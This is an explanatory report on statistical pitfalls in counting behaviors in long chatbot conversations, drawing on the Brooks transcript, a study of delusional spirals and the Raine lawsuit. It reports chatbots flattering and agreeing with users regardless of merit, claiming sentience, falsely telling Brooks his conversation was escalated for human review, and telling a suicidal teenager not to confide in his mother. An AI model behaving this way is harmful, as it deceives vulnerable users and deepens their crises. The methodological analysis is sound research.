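# Counting behaviors in a single long AI conversation: statistical pitfalls and sound practice

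## What is counted, and what the counts are used to claim

Counting behaviors in a chatbot conversation means sorting its messages into defined categories and reporting how often each category occurs. Social scientists call this method content analysis and have long applied it to interviews, newspapers and speeches. Researchers and journalists now apply it to long chatbot conversations, especially ones that ended badly for the user. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of the chatbot's replies that agreed with the user. How strongly that percentage supports a claim depends on the claim and on how people produced the percentage.

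In this report, a *message* is one uninterrupted contribution by the user or the chatbot. A *code* is a defined category, such as "claims to be sentient", that a message either fits or does not fit. A *codebook* is the written list of codes with their definitions, examples and counterexamples. A *coder* assigns the codes, and may be a person or a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that also runs the chatbots. An LLM in this role is an *LLM coder*. Many of the codes concern *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit.

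### The Brooks conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe while talking with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, and Brooks's paranoia lasted around three weeks. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published an analysis that October. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, notes that they are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Readers can't judge from a handful of quotations whether the alarming passages are typical of a text that long,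 which is a good reason to count how often such passages occur.

Adler ran a set of classifiers, programs that label messages by category as a human coder would, on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had developed the classifiers as part of research with MIT and released them openly earlier in 2025. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness". These percentages reportedly come from a single sample of 200 messages. Landymore's article doesn't mention the sample, so its readers will naturally assume the figures cover the whole exchange.

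In November 2025, Brooks sued OpenAI over the conversation. His suit is one of a group whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused mental health crises and deaths (NPR, 2026).

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. An earlier preprint with the same title (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers got the logs and what they did with them.

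Participants came mainly through an online survey and the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The survey was open from September 2025 to January 2026, and the team advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs. Journalists referred some participants after looking into the events behind the logs, and the researchers thank Brooks, among others, in the acknowledgments for putting them in touch with people. The researchers then excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not easily parse, and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Because of that last exclusion, the presence of delusional content in all 19 logs is a result of how they were selected and cannot count as a finding.

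The participants contributed very unequal amounts. One person supplied 121,415 messages in 984 conversations, or 31% of the total, and the top three together supplied 57%. Five people supplied one conversation each, together less than 1% of the messages. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, an article from the university's own AI institute, describes the data as "19 real conversations", which is too low by a factor of 250. The mistake is easy to make because the study has different totals for users, conversations and messages.

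The team wrote its codes after reading logs from these same users. Six of them concern sycophancy and range from restating what the user said to dismissing evidence against the user's view. Others cover romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health. The main results are these:

| Behavior | Result | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot shows at least one kind of sycophancy | more than 70% | chatbot messages |
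| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% | chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates or summarizes what the user said | 36.3% | chatbot messages |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 21.2% | chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | user messages |
| Message shows any sign of delusion | more than 45% | all messages |
| User expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 15 people | 19 participants |
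| User expresses suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 69 messages | all user messages |
| User expresses violent thoughts toward others | 82 messages | all user messages |

The preprint is inconsistent about two of these numbers. It puts sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in its introduction but at more than 70% in a chart, and it reports romantic interest from all 19 users in one place but from 15 in another. The study's web page, which cites the published version, has the lower figure in both cases. Both mismatches may be simple errors. The sycophancy figures could also differ because they were calculated in different ways from the same labels. The chart averages the participants' individual rates, giving each person equal weight, while a rate pooled over all messages would mostly reflect the three heaviest users.

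### From transcript to figure

Adler's percentages and those of Moore and colleagues came from the same sequence of steps, and each step involves a choice that can change the final number.

1. Select the transcript. This is less simple than it sounds, since ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree: a user who edits a message or asks for a new reply starts a fresh branch. Moore and colleagues followed one branch per conversation and left out the rest, so most replies that a user rejected and replaced never entered the count. They also note that the logs often do not contain a user's whole history with chatbots.

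2. Divide it into units. Moore and colleagues labeled single messages and showed the coder the three preceding messages for context. Someone else might label sentences, whole conversations or days.

3. Write the codes. "Unwavering agreement" is one code, while the 70% figure for sycophancy covers any of six, including a plain restatement of the user's point. So it would be a mistake to set 85% beside 70% and conclude that ChatGPT was more sycophantic with Brooks than with the 19 participants.

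4. Assign the codes. Moore and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, as their LLM coder, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones on a test set of 560. For each code the model gave every message a score from 0 to 10. The team set the cut-off at seven for most codes and at nine for those about harm and a few others, to keep false alarms down. Raising a cut-off can only lower a count or leave it where it was, though nothing in the transcript has changed.

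5. Count. The number of marked messages becomes a rate only after somebody divides it by a *denominator*, the number of units or occasions in which the behavior could have occurred. The table above uses four different ones.

6. Compare. A rate of 85% sounds high, but to call it unusually high somebody has to know the rate somewhere else: in another part of the same conversation, with another user, or with another model.

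7. Infer. The analyst moves from the messages that the coder labeled to something wider, such as the rest of the transcript or the behavior of the chatbot with other people.

The last step gets the least attention in news reports, and it is where the same percentage can turn into quite different claims.

### A claim about the transcript

The most modest use of a count is to describe what happened in this one conversation, such as the share of ChatGPT's replies to Brooks in those weeks that showed unwavering agreement. If a coder labels every reply, and labels each correctly, that share has no sampling error. A confidence interval around it would be meaningless because nothing remains to estimate. Labeling every reply does not remove coding errors, however. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the LLM coder marked 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two members of the team who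 read all 81 confirmed the label for 69.

A sample is different. Suppose Adler's 200 messages were all ChatGPT's and that he drew them at random from the whole exchange. The standard error of a proportion *p* from a random sample of *n* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025,

and about twice that on either side gives a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. If the 200 included Brooks's own messages, only about 100 replies stand behind the figure, and the interval widens to about 78% to 92%. Either way the conclusion that ChatGPT mostly agreed with Brooks is safe from this source of error.

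Sampling error also shrinks as the sample takes up more of the transcript. For a sample of *n* replies from a transcript of *N*, the standard error should also be multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). In a transcript of 2,000 replies, a sample of 200 gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points and a sample of 1,000 gives 1.6. A sample of all 2,000 is a full count, so its margin is zero.

This arithmetic works only if the analyst draws the messages at random. The messages don't have to be independent of one another, because the only randomness is in which ones the analyst picks. If an analyst instead takes 200 consecutive messages, or the 200 from the worst day, the formula can't support conclusions about the rest of the transcript, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not help.

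Some claims about a transcript need no rate, because one message is enough to show that a behavior occurred. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and later that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

### A claim about this user and this model

People often use a count from one log to make a claim that goes beyond that log. Someone who says that ChatGPT *tended* to agree with Brooks is describing a disposition, and implies that it would have kept agreeing with him had the conversation gone on for another week. Chatbots normally choose their words partly by chance, so the same message from Brooks could have drawn a different reply, as can happen when a user regenerates a response. The transcript is therefore one of many that the same two parties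 could have produced, and even a perfect count of every message leaves uncertainty about the underlying tendency.

The uncertainty in a behavior's rate is hard to estimate from a single conversation. Each reply depends on what came before it, so a thousand replies in one thread carry less information about a tendency than a thousand replies to unconnected questions. Several conversations between the same person and the same model are more useful because they show how much the rate varies from one conversation to the next. In the study by Moore and colleagues, an analyst can examine this variation for the participant with 984 conversations, but not for the five participants with one conversation each.

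A tendency of this kind also depends on both the user and the AI. A user who keeps asking for encouragement will probably get more of it than one who asks for objections, and the percentage alone is not enough to determine how much each party contributed.

### A claim about the model and its users in general

The widest claim is about how a chatbot behaves across its users. For this claim, one transcript is one observation, however long it is. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 85% of its replies to a tenth of users and in 30% of its replies to the rest, so that the average over users is 35.5%. An analyst who counts a single user's transcript without error will report either 85% or 30%, and labeling more replies to that user won't bring the figure closer to 35.5%. If the analyst instead draws 100 users at random and counts a transcript from each, the average will be within about three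 percentage points of the true figure 95 times in 100.

OpenAI, for example, estimates that around 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.01% of messages do, according to figures quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. Outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust, and NPR notes that it could not verify the figure independently.

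Researchers without access to a company's traffic can hold many conversations themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of 56 such conversations of 20 turns each, compares how different models encourage or resist disordered and conspiratorial thinking. It also compares the ordinary chat interface with the programming interface that most tests use. For a general claim about the models, the relevant sample size is at most 56, and smaller for any one model. This design separates the model's contribution from the user's much better than an existing transcript can, but it can't measure how often real users steer a conversation that way.

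Moore and colleagues are careful about what they claim from their counts. They write that their sample, which was recruited from people who reported harm, is not representative, and that their codes describe what happened to the participants but do not distinguish delusional logs from others. News coverage is less careful, and sometimes so are the parties to a dispute. OpenAI told Nolan that the Brooks conversation took place with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. If the improvements are real, that is a fair reply to a claim about how ChatGPT behaves with users today, but it does not answer a claim about what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks.

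Adler also used the percentages to make a claim that goes beyond the transcript. He wrote that if OpenAI had been running its own classifiers, "the concerning signs were there". The classifiers did mark most of the replies in the sample, but the company could have used them to pick Brooks out of hundreds of millions of users only if they mark far fewer replies in ordinary conversations. A rate of 85% is a strong signal if the classifiers find unwavering agreement in 20% of replies to a typical user, but close to no signal if they find it in 80%. The Brooks transcript alone is not enough to tell which is true.

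## Choosing the unit and the denominator

To compare Adler's 85% with another figure, a reader has to know what it is 85% of. The analyst chooses what counts as one instance and what to divide by, and either choice can change the result severalfold for the same transcript.

### One text, several rates

In an invented conversation, a chatbot writes 20 messages, with 160 sentences and 2,400 words in total. The conversation has four episodes, where an *episode* is a run of messages on one topic or task. The chatbot uses 60 words to praise the user, spread over 12 sentences, nine messages and all four episodes.

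| Unit | Units with praise | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 60 | 2,400 | 2.5% |
| Sentence | 12 | 160 | 7.5% |
| Message | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Episode | 4 | 4 | 100% |

All four rates are correct. A journalist who wrote that the chatbot praised the user "45% of the time" would make many readers think that nearly half of the text was praise. The 2.5% figure misleads in the other direction, because almost half of the replies contained some praise. The message is usually a sensible unit because users read and answer whole messages, but the report should say that a marked message contains the behavior *at least once*.

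The rates rise down the table because a larger unit has more room for at least one instance. If each sentence has probability *p* of containing the behavior, independently of the others, then a message of *k* sentences contains it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 5%, the chance that a message contains any praise is about 10% for a message of two sentences and 64% for a message of 20. If a user writes two sentences at a time and a chatbot writes 20, the chatbot will be more than six times as likely to praise the user in a given message as the reverse, even if both give praise equally often per sentence. The same thing can happen when comparing two models if one writes longer replies.

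The formula exaggerates the effect of message length when instances cluster. For example, a chatbot that puts all its praise in the opening sentence will have the same rate per message however long its messages are. An analyst can check for an effect of length by grouping messages of similar length and computing the rate in each group. If the rate rises with length, it is better to compare only messages of similar length or to also report a rate per 1,000 words.

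Moore and colleagues instructed their LLM coder to quote every passage in a message that fit the code and to score the message as a whole. A very long reply could therefore receive the code because of one short phrase. Researchers could also use the quotations to count passages.

Their preprint also has a real example of the effect of a larger unit. In one chart caption, they write that participants assign personhood to the chatbot 47.9% of the time, but in their results table the same code applies to 18.7% of user messages, averaged across participants. The larger figure appears to be the chance of at least one such message in a window of three. They calculated such chances with the formula above, using messages in place of sentences, and a rate of about 19.5% per message gives 1 − (1 − 0.195)³ ≈ 48%. They acknowledge that treating the messages as independent is inaccurate.

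The unit can also be a whole participant, and the count then depends on how many marked messages a participant needs to qualify. Moore and colleagues' preprint gives two counts of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, 19 and 15, and a threshold probably explains the difference. Their table counts a participant only if the coder marked at least five of that person's messages, and 15 participants (79%) meet that threshold. A count of participants with at least one marked message could well reach 19. Even five may be too low for the longest logs. The heaviest user's log has 121,415 messages. If the user wrote about half of them, a coder that wrongly marked one in a thousand of the user's messages would produce about 60 false marks.

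### The counts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and both sides have cited counts from his chat history in court filings. The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, six times as often. OpenAI responded in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times, according to The Star's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame in teen’s death by suicide* (2025).

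Both counts can be accurate, because a mention is only the appearance of a word or topic. A reply can mention suicide to recommend a crisis line, to ask whether the user is safe, to discourage an attempt or to encourage one. The US crisis line is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that recommends it by name could add to both sides' totals. The parents' lawyers do not claim that every mention did harm, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and suggested that Raine reach out for help. But they call the resources perfunctory and object that ChatGPT then continued the conversation.

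Counting by message is awkward because one long reply can contain a referral to a crisis line in one paragraph and something dangerous in another. If coders mark every behavior that occurs at least once, OpenAI can correctly count that reply as a referral and the parents can correctly count it as a failure. To resolve this, coders have to code smaller passages or judge the reply as a whole.

A word search can also miss very important replies. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Raine that it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain. The sentence the lawyers quote does not contain the word "suicide".

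The sixfold ratio compares totals without adjusting for how much each party wrote. If, for illustration, Raine wrote 100,000 words and ChatGPT wrote eleven times as many, his rate would be 213/100 ≈ 2.1 mentions per 1,000 words and ChatGPT's would be 1,275/1,100 ≈ 1.2, or about half of his. These word totals are invented, but chatbots often write much more than their users, so adjusting for length would probably lower the ratio.

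Whether to make the correction depends on the claim. If the claim is about how much talk of suicide ChatGPT showed Raine, the total is the better figure, since he could read all of it. A claim that ChatGPT discussed suicide more heavily than he did needs a rate per word or per message. Neither figure shows who raised the subject, which depends on the order of the messages.

OpenAI's figure has no denominator. A hundred referrals would be high if 110 of Raine's messages called for one and low if 1,000 did. The complaint contains several possible denominators. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. A hundred referrals come to 47 per 100 of Raine's own mentions, 27 per 100 flagged messages, and 55 per 100 messages flagged with more than 50% confidence. None of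 these is a response rate, because several referrals may have followed one message and none may have followed another. Calculating a response rate would require finding each message that called for a referral and reading the reply.

The lawyers also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They write that over roughly the same period, Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. If a "chat" here means a message, flagged messages grew about as fast as messages overall, and the flagged share stayed near 1%. This does little to weaken the parents' case, because 20 flagged messages a week from one teenager are a reason to act, however many other messages he sends.

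### Counting only where the behavior could occur

Researchers who study spoken conversation met these problems long before chatbots. Emanuel Schegloff helped found conversation analysis, a field that studies recordings in fine detail to work out what people are doing with each utterance. His 1993 paper, *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, discusses what is wrong with many counts of conversational behavior under the headings of denominator, numerator and domain.

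A rate per minute or per utterance treats every moment as an equal opportunity for the behavior. Laughter, for example, is mostly a response to something, so a person's laughs per minute can be high either because they laugh easily or because they heard a lot of jokes. The denominator should be the number of occasions on which the behavior would have been relevant. Absences then become informative too, because each one is an occasion, such as a joke, when laughter would have been relevant but didn't occur.

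Conversation analysts define such occasions narrowly. *Beginning to respond*, a study listed among Schegloff's papers, covers "well" only where it opens an answer to a "what" or "why" type of question. Speakers use it there to warn the listener that the answer will not be straightforward. A count of every "well" in a transcript would mix those warnings with other uses of the word, such as remarks about someone's health.

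Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals shows how much this choice can matter for chatbots. The LLM coder marked 475 chatbot messages as discouraging self-harm, which averaged 0.2% of chatbot messages across participants. After the 69 user messages that expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred to outside help in 56.4% of cases. The second figure is more useful for judging safety because most messages in the logs had nothing to do with self-harm.

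Even so, the 69 messages can't be all the relevant occasions. Two discouraging replies after each one would account for only 138 of the 475 discouraging replies. Some of the others may be coding errors, and many presumably answered vaguer signs of distress, since the codebook lets a reply count as discouragement when the user has not stated a clear plan. A broader definition of the occasion would include those exchanges and give a different rate.

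For agreement, the relevant occasions are user messages that put forward something to agree or disagree with, such as a claim, a proposal or a judgment. Consider two invented conversations:

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 200 | 200 |
| User messages that put something forward | 80 | 160 |
| Replies that agree with it | 72 | 96 |
| Agreement as a share of all replies | 36% | 48% |
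| Agreement as a share of occasions | 90% | 60% |

The chatbot is more agreeable in A when the denominator is correctly limited to turns where the user asserted something. In A, it hardly ever objected to those assertions. The usual measure ranks B higher because the user in A mostly asked for things to be done.

Sycophancy needs an even narrower denominator, because it means agreement regardless of merit. Suppose that 50 of the 80 claims in A were sound and 30 were mistaken, and that the chatbot agreed with all 50 sound claims and 22 of the mistaken ones. The relevant rate is 22 out of 30, or 73%. This rate is harder to obtain, since somebody has to decide which claims were mistaken.

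The same reasoning gives a rough check on Adler's 85%. Suppose that a quarter of Brooks's messages contained nothing to agree with, only requests for, say, a calculation or a draft. True agreement could then occur in at most 75% of the replies, so a rate of 85% would mean that the classifier had found agreement where none was possible in at least 10% of all replies. Someone with the transcript could test this by labeling Brooks's messages. The coder should not see the replies, because an enthusiastic "exactly!" makes the preceding message look more like a claim.

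For the numerator, Schegloff argues that an analyst should add together only instances that serve the same function in the conversation. When a user asks for a table and the chatbot begins with "Absolutely", it is accepting a request rather than agreeing with a claim. If a coder in conversation A marked 50 such replies as agreement, the count would rise from 72 to 122 and the share of all replies from 36% to 61%. A coder who looked only for words of agreement could also undercount, for example by missing a chatbot that accepts a user's claim of a miraculous invention by starting to draft the patent application.

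In *Confirming Allusions* (1996), Schegloff showed that people who agree by repeating what someone has just said can also be confirming that they themselves had hinted at the point earlier without saying it outright. A chatbot's restatement of the user's idea may be an endorsement, a check on whether it has understood, or a lead-in to an objection. Moore and colleagues count such restatements as sycophancy, so part of their total could come from replies that don't endorse the user's idea.

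The domain is the kind of talk from which the instances come. People follow different conventions in an interview, a lesson and a chat between friends, so a rate from one may not hold in another. Chatbot logs mix these kinds of talk. Raine started with homework, and by his parents' count 67% of his conversations included mental health themes. Moore and colleagues partly address this mixing by excluding text that the user and the chatbot are not addressing to each other, such as a poem the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else. In their codebook, role-play between the user and the chatbot counts toward romantic interest, but role-play does not count toward violent thoughts. If a participant spent hours in romantic role-play, the decision to include it could account for most of their measured rate of romantic interest.

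Schegloff was not against numbers as such. In a later interview, *On conversation analysis*, he answered the complaint that his field avoids them by noting that his first published study dealt with some 500 instances. Tanya Stivers went further, arguing in 2015 that researchers can code conversation formally and count the results once close analysis has established what a practice does and where it occurs. Kendrick (2017) cites her work in discussing a wider set of methods for the field, in which experiments would complement the observation of natural talk but not replace it.

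Stivers's order of work suits chatbot transcripts well. The analyst reads closely, settles what counts as an occasion and what counts as a response, and only then codes and counts. However, a coding sheet makes coders mark doubtful cases yes or no, and labeling the occasions is a second coding task with its own errors. What conversation analysts have learned about people may also not apply to chatbots. A friend who seldom says "absolutely" means something by it, but the word may serve no particular purpose when a chatbot opens most of its replies with it. Even so, a rate per occasion with some errors is usually better evidence about a tendency to agree than an exact rate per message.

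### Pooled rates and averages per person

When a study covers several people, the result also depends on how the analyst combines their data. A *pooled rate* is the total number of marked messages divided by the total number of messages. A *per-person average* is the mean of the individual rates. Suppose one user receives 900 replies, half of them romantic, and nine other users receive 100 replies each, 5% of them romantic. The pooled rate is 495/1,800 = 27.5%, and the per-person average is 9.5%.

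Moore and colleagues report the number of marked messages for each code and the per-person average, but not a pooled rate. They marked 35,382 user messages as assigning personhood to the chatbot. If those messages are the 19.5% on which their three-message figure is based, users wrote about 181,000 messages and chatbots about 210,000. The pooled rates below are estimates based on these totals.

| Code (chatbot messages) | Marked messages | Pooled rate (estimate) | Per-person average |
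|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romantic interest | 45,086 | 21% | 9.1% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 50,613 | 24% | 21.2% |
| Praises or encourages the user | 134,628 | 64% | 65.0% |
| Restates what the user said | 78,264 | 37% | 36.3% |
| Ascribes grand significance | 75,450 | 36% | 37.5% |

Romantic interest is more than twice as common in the pooled figures, so it must have been concentrated among the heavier users. The 9.1% figure is therefore far below the share of all chatbot messages that express it. Even if chatbots had written all 391,562 messages, the pooled rate would be 11.5%, still above 9.1%, so the conclusion about heavier users does not depend on the estimate.

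The choice of method probably doesn't explain why the preprint gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 80% and more than 70%. The last three rows of the table are the most common kinds of sycophancy, and their rates are nearly the same under either method. If chatbots wrote only half of all the messages, the pooled rate for praise would rise to 69%, still just four points above the average. The combined figure could shift by more than the individual rates, because one message can fit several codes and the overlaps are unknown. "More than 70%" could also mean 79%, in which case a small shift would be enough. But the introduction cites the chart as its source for the 80%, and the chart's caption gives 70%. I think the mismatch is more likely to be a number left over from an earlier draft than an unmentioned switch of method.

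The pooled rate suits claims about the body of messages, and the per-person average suits claims about the participants. But the per-person average gives a log of 125 messages the same weight as one of 121,415, and a few unusual replies can easily distort the rate from such a short log. Where the two methods differ as much as they do for romantic interest, a study should report both and preferably show each person's rate.

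The same choice arises within a single conversation. If the ten users in the example above were instead ten days of one conversation, the rate across all replies would be 27.5% and the average of the daily rates would be 9.5%, though the rate on nine of the ten days would be 5%. A pooled rate for a three-week exchange like Brooks's mostly describes the days when he and ChatGPT wrote the most.

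## Categories written after reading the transcript

Analysts usually read a transcript before deciding what to count in it. Suppose a journalist reads a long conversation, notices that the chatbot keeps comparing the user to famous scientists, writes a code called "compares the user to a genius" and finds that it fits 12% of the replies. The 12% is a good description of the transcript, since the journalist knew from reading that the comparisons occurred but not how common they were. But it doesn't test the hypothesis that the chatbot flatters its user. A test must be able to produce evidence against the hypothesis, and this count could never have been zero because the journalist wrote the code after seeing examples.

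The wording of a code also adapts to the transcript. If some replies compare the user to a prophet, the journalist will probably widen the definition to include them. Each change makes sense, but the final code fits one chatbot's way of flattering. In another transcript, the chatbot might flatter the user by predicting that they will become rich, and the code would miss it.

Choosing codes because they look common in a set of replies, then measuring their rates in the same replies, tends to overstate those rates. Suppose an analyst reads 100 replies with 20 candidate codes in mind, each of which would fit 10% of the whole transcript. Some codes will fit more than 10 of those replies by chance, and if the codes vary independently, the most frequent one will fit about 16 on average. If the analyst keeps that code and uses the same 100 replies to estimate its rate, the estimate will be about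 16% when the true figure is 10%.

Adler largely avoided these problems, because he used existing classifiers that nobody had fitted to the Brooks conversation.

### From 53 codes to 28

To develop their codes, Moore and colleagues had five team members read samples of the logs and the only three complete logs they had at that point. They drew up an initial list of 53 codes from this reading and from clinical sources, including two questionnaires for rating psychiatric symptoms. In each of three rounds, team members labeled sampled messages by hand, had an LLM label the same messages, and changed the codebook where the labels disagreed. They ended with 28 codes, which they say they selected to balance potential for concern or harm with prevalence in the logs.

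Several of their choices could have moved the reported figures:

| Choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Keeping codes partly because they are common | Raises the typical rate in the results |
| Keeping codes partly because they are worrying | Makes the results as a whole more alarming, but changes no single rate |
| Excluding logs without evidence of delusions | Raises the rates of delusional content |
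| Ignoring text meant for a third person | Lowers rates |
| Combining several codes into one category | Raises the category's rate above that of most single codes |
| Requiring a score of nine instead of seven | Lowers a rate or leaves it unchanged |

The bias in the 100-reply example is probably small here, because the final rates come from far more messages than the team used to refine the codes. The fit between codes and logs is a bigger concern. The team even used its own codes for delusions to decide which logs showed evidence of delusions.

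The selection also means that the study can show how often the chatbots praised these users but not how often they challenged them. Two of the 28 codes cover a chatbot discouraging self-harm or violence, but none covers it disagreeing with the user, correcting a mistake or suggesting a break.

One code covers "metaphysical themes" and lists awakening, recursion, spiral, resonance, lattice and emergence among its examples. Someone who had not read logs like these would be unlikely to think of "lattice". The code applies to 41.7% of chatbot messages, averaged across participants, and is the most common chatbot code after praise. A chatbot that encouraged a delusion about spies or the stock market might rarely receive it. The definition also covers metaphysical messages that use other words, so applying the code takes more than a word search.

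This code also contributes to the finding that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusion. Its definition includes astrology, which the definition of delusional thinking explicitly excludes as a commonly held belief. A user's message about star signs could therefore count toward the 45% but not toward the 15.5% of user messages that show delusional thinking. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, suggest judging such labels by how little the text surprises a reader who has seen the label. Someone told that a message shows "signs of delusion" would probably not expect it to be about star signs.

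Some codes can't be safely compared because their cut-offs differ. The chatbot's expression of friendly attachment to the user, one of the twelve codes with a cut-off of nine, applies to 10.8% of chatbot messages. The matching code for users has a cut-off of seven and applies to 21.6% of user messages. The stricter cut-off for chatbots could account for some or all of that difference. Likewise, the chatbots restated the user's point in 36.3% of messages under a cut-off of nine and ascribed grand significance in 37.5% under a cut-off of seven. With the same cut-off for both, the order might well be reversed.

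### One analysis among many

These choices matter more once an analyst moves from describing a transcript to testing a hypothesis about it. Suppose an analyst has 20 codes and tests whether each is more common in one half of a conversation than in the other, and that in truth none of them is. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of such cases. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

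1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An analyst who reports only the codes that "worked" will have something to report almost two times in three, even when there is no real effect. Overlapping codes make the tests less independent, which usually lowers this chance.

Some methodologists reject this use of the 64% figure. *p-Hacking in the Formal Inference Approach* (2026) argues that only the nominal error rate, here 5%, is relevant to formal inference, and that comparing it with an "actual" rate is inappropriate. This argument is reasonable for a claim about one code that the analyst named beforehand. But somebody may have picked the code in a news story because its test came out positive, and the 64% figure shows how easily such a code turns up.

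An analyst can have the same problem after running only one test. Testing whether a chatbot praised the user more in one part of a conversation than in another requires four choices. Praise could mean compliments only, compliments and agreement, or both of these plus flattering restatements. The cut-off for the LLM coder's score could be six, seven or eight. The unit could be the sentence or the message. The analyst could divide the conversation into halves, into weeks, or at a turning point in the story. Together, these options allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 analyses. The formula above doesn't apply directly, because analyses of the same messages tend to agree. The chance of at least one false positive among the 54 is somewhere between 5%, which it would be if they always agreed, and 94%, which it would be if they were independent.

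Someone who has read the transcript may run only one of the 54 analyses and not feel that they chose it. If the praise seemed to increase sharply after a particular evening, dividing the conversation there feels natural, but dividing it into weeks would have felt just as natural if the praise had seemed to rise slowly. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a garden of forking paths. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), they distinguish it from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, and a researcher who would have chosen a different test can't take it at face value.

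Gelman and Loken discuss a study that found women at peak fertility to be three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. The researchers told critics that they had set out to test a single hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them but point out that a pattern in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have supported the theory. The choice of fertile days was flexible too. A similar study in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14 of the cycle instead of 6 to 14, and left several other days out of the comparison. The hypothesis that "the chatbot became more sycophantic" leaves at least as much room to decide what counts as evidence after reading the transcript.

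A researcher could admit that a different transcript would have led to a different analysis, but reply that a report should say what its author found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this answer, but they say that anyone who gives it can no longer argue from the p-value. For a single transcript, this is often acceptable, because the researcher keeps the description and gives up only the claim of statistical significance.

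The problem is worse if the analyst hides where the hypothesis came from. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, called this "hypothesizing after the results are known," which means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. An analyst who notices that praise rose after a certain evening, and then writes that the study "tested whether" it did, leads readers to think the prediction could have failed. Researchers disagree about how much this harms science. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, contests the twelve costs that Kerr listed. Either way, an analyst reporting on one transcript can easily avoid the problem by adding a sentence that says the idea came from reading it.

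Using an LLM to code the transcript gives the analyst more choices, since they must also pick a model and a prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer errors.

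Their results on deliberate manipulation are more worrying. Where the human labels showed no effect, the researchers could produce a significant one 94.4% of the time by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. Where there was a true effect, they could make it disappear in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Their tests compared groups of texts, so the percentages don't apply directly to a rate in one conversation. But an expert witness could also try several prompts and submit the most helpful result, and no one could tell from the final labels that this had happened.

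### The case for reading first

Analysts still have good reason to read some of the transcript before writing their codes. Egami and colleagues observe that theory or earlier research rarely determines a whole codebook, and that researchers doing content analysis by hand typically read some of the documents first. Moore and colleagues had little earlier work on delusional spirals to draw on. Clinical questionnaires rate a patient's symptoms and have no category for a chatbot that claims to be waking up. If the team had based its codes on those questionnaires alone, it could have missed much of what the chatbots contributed.

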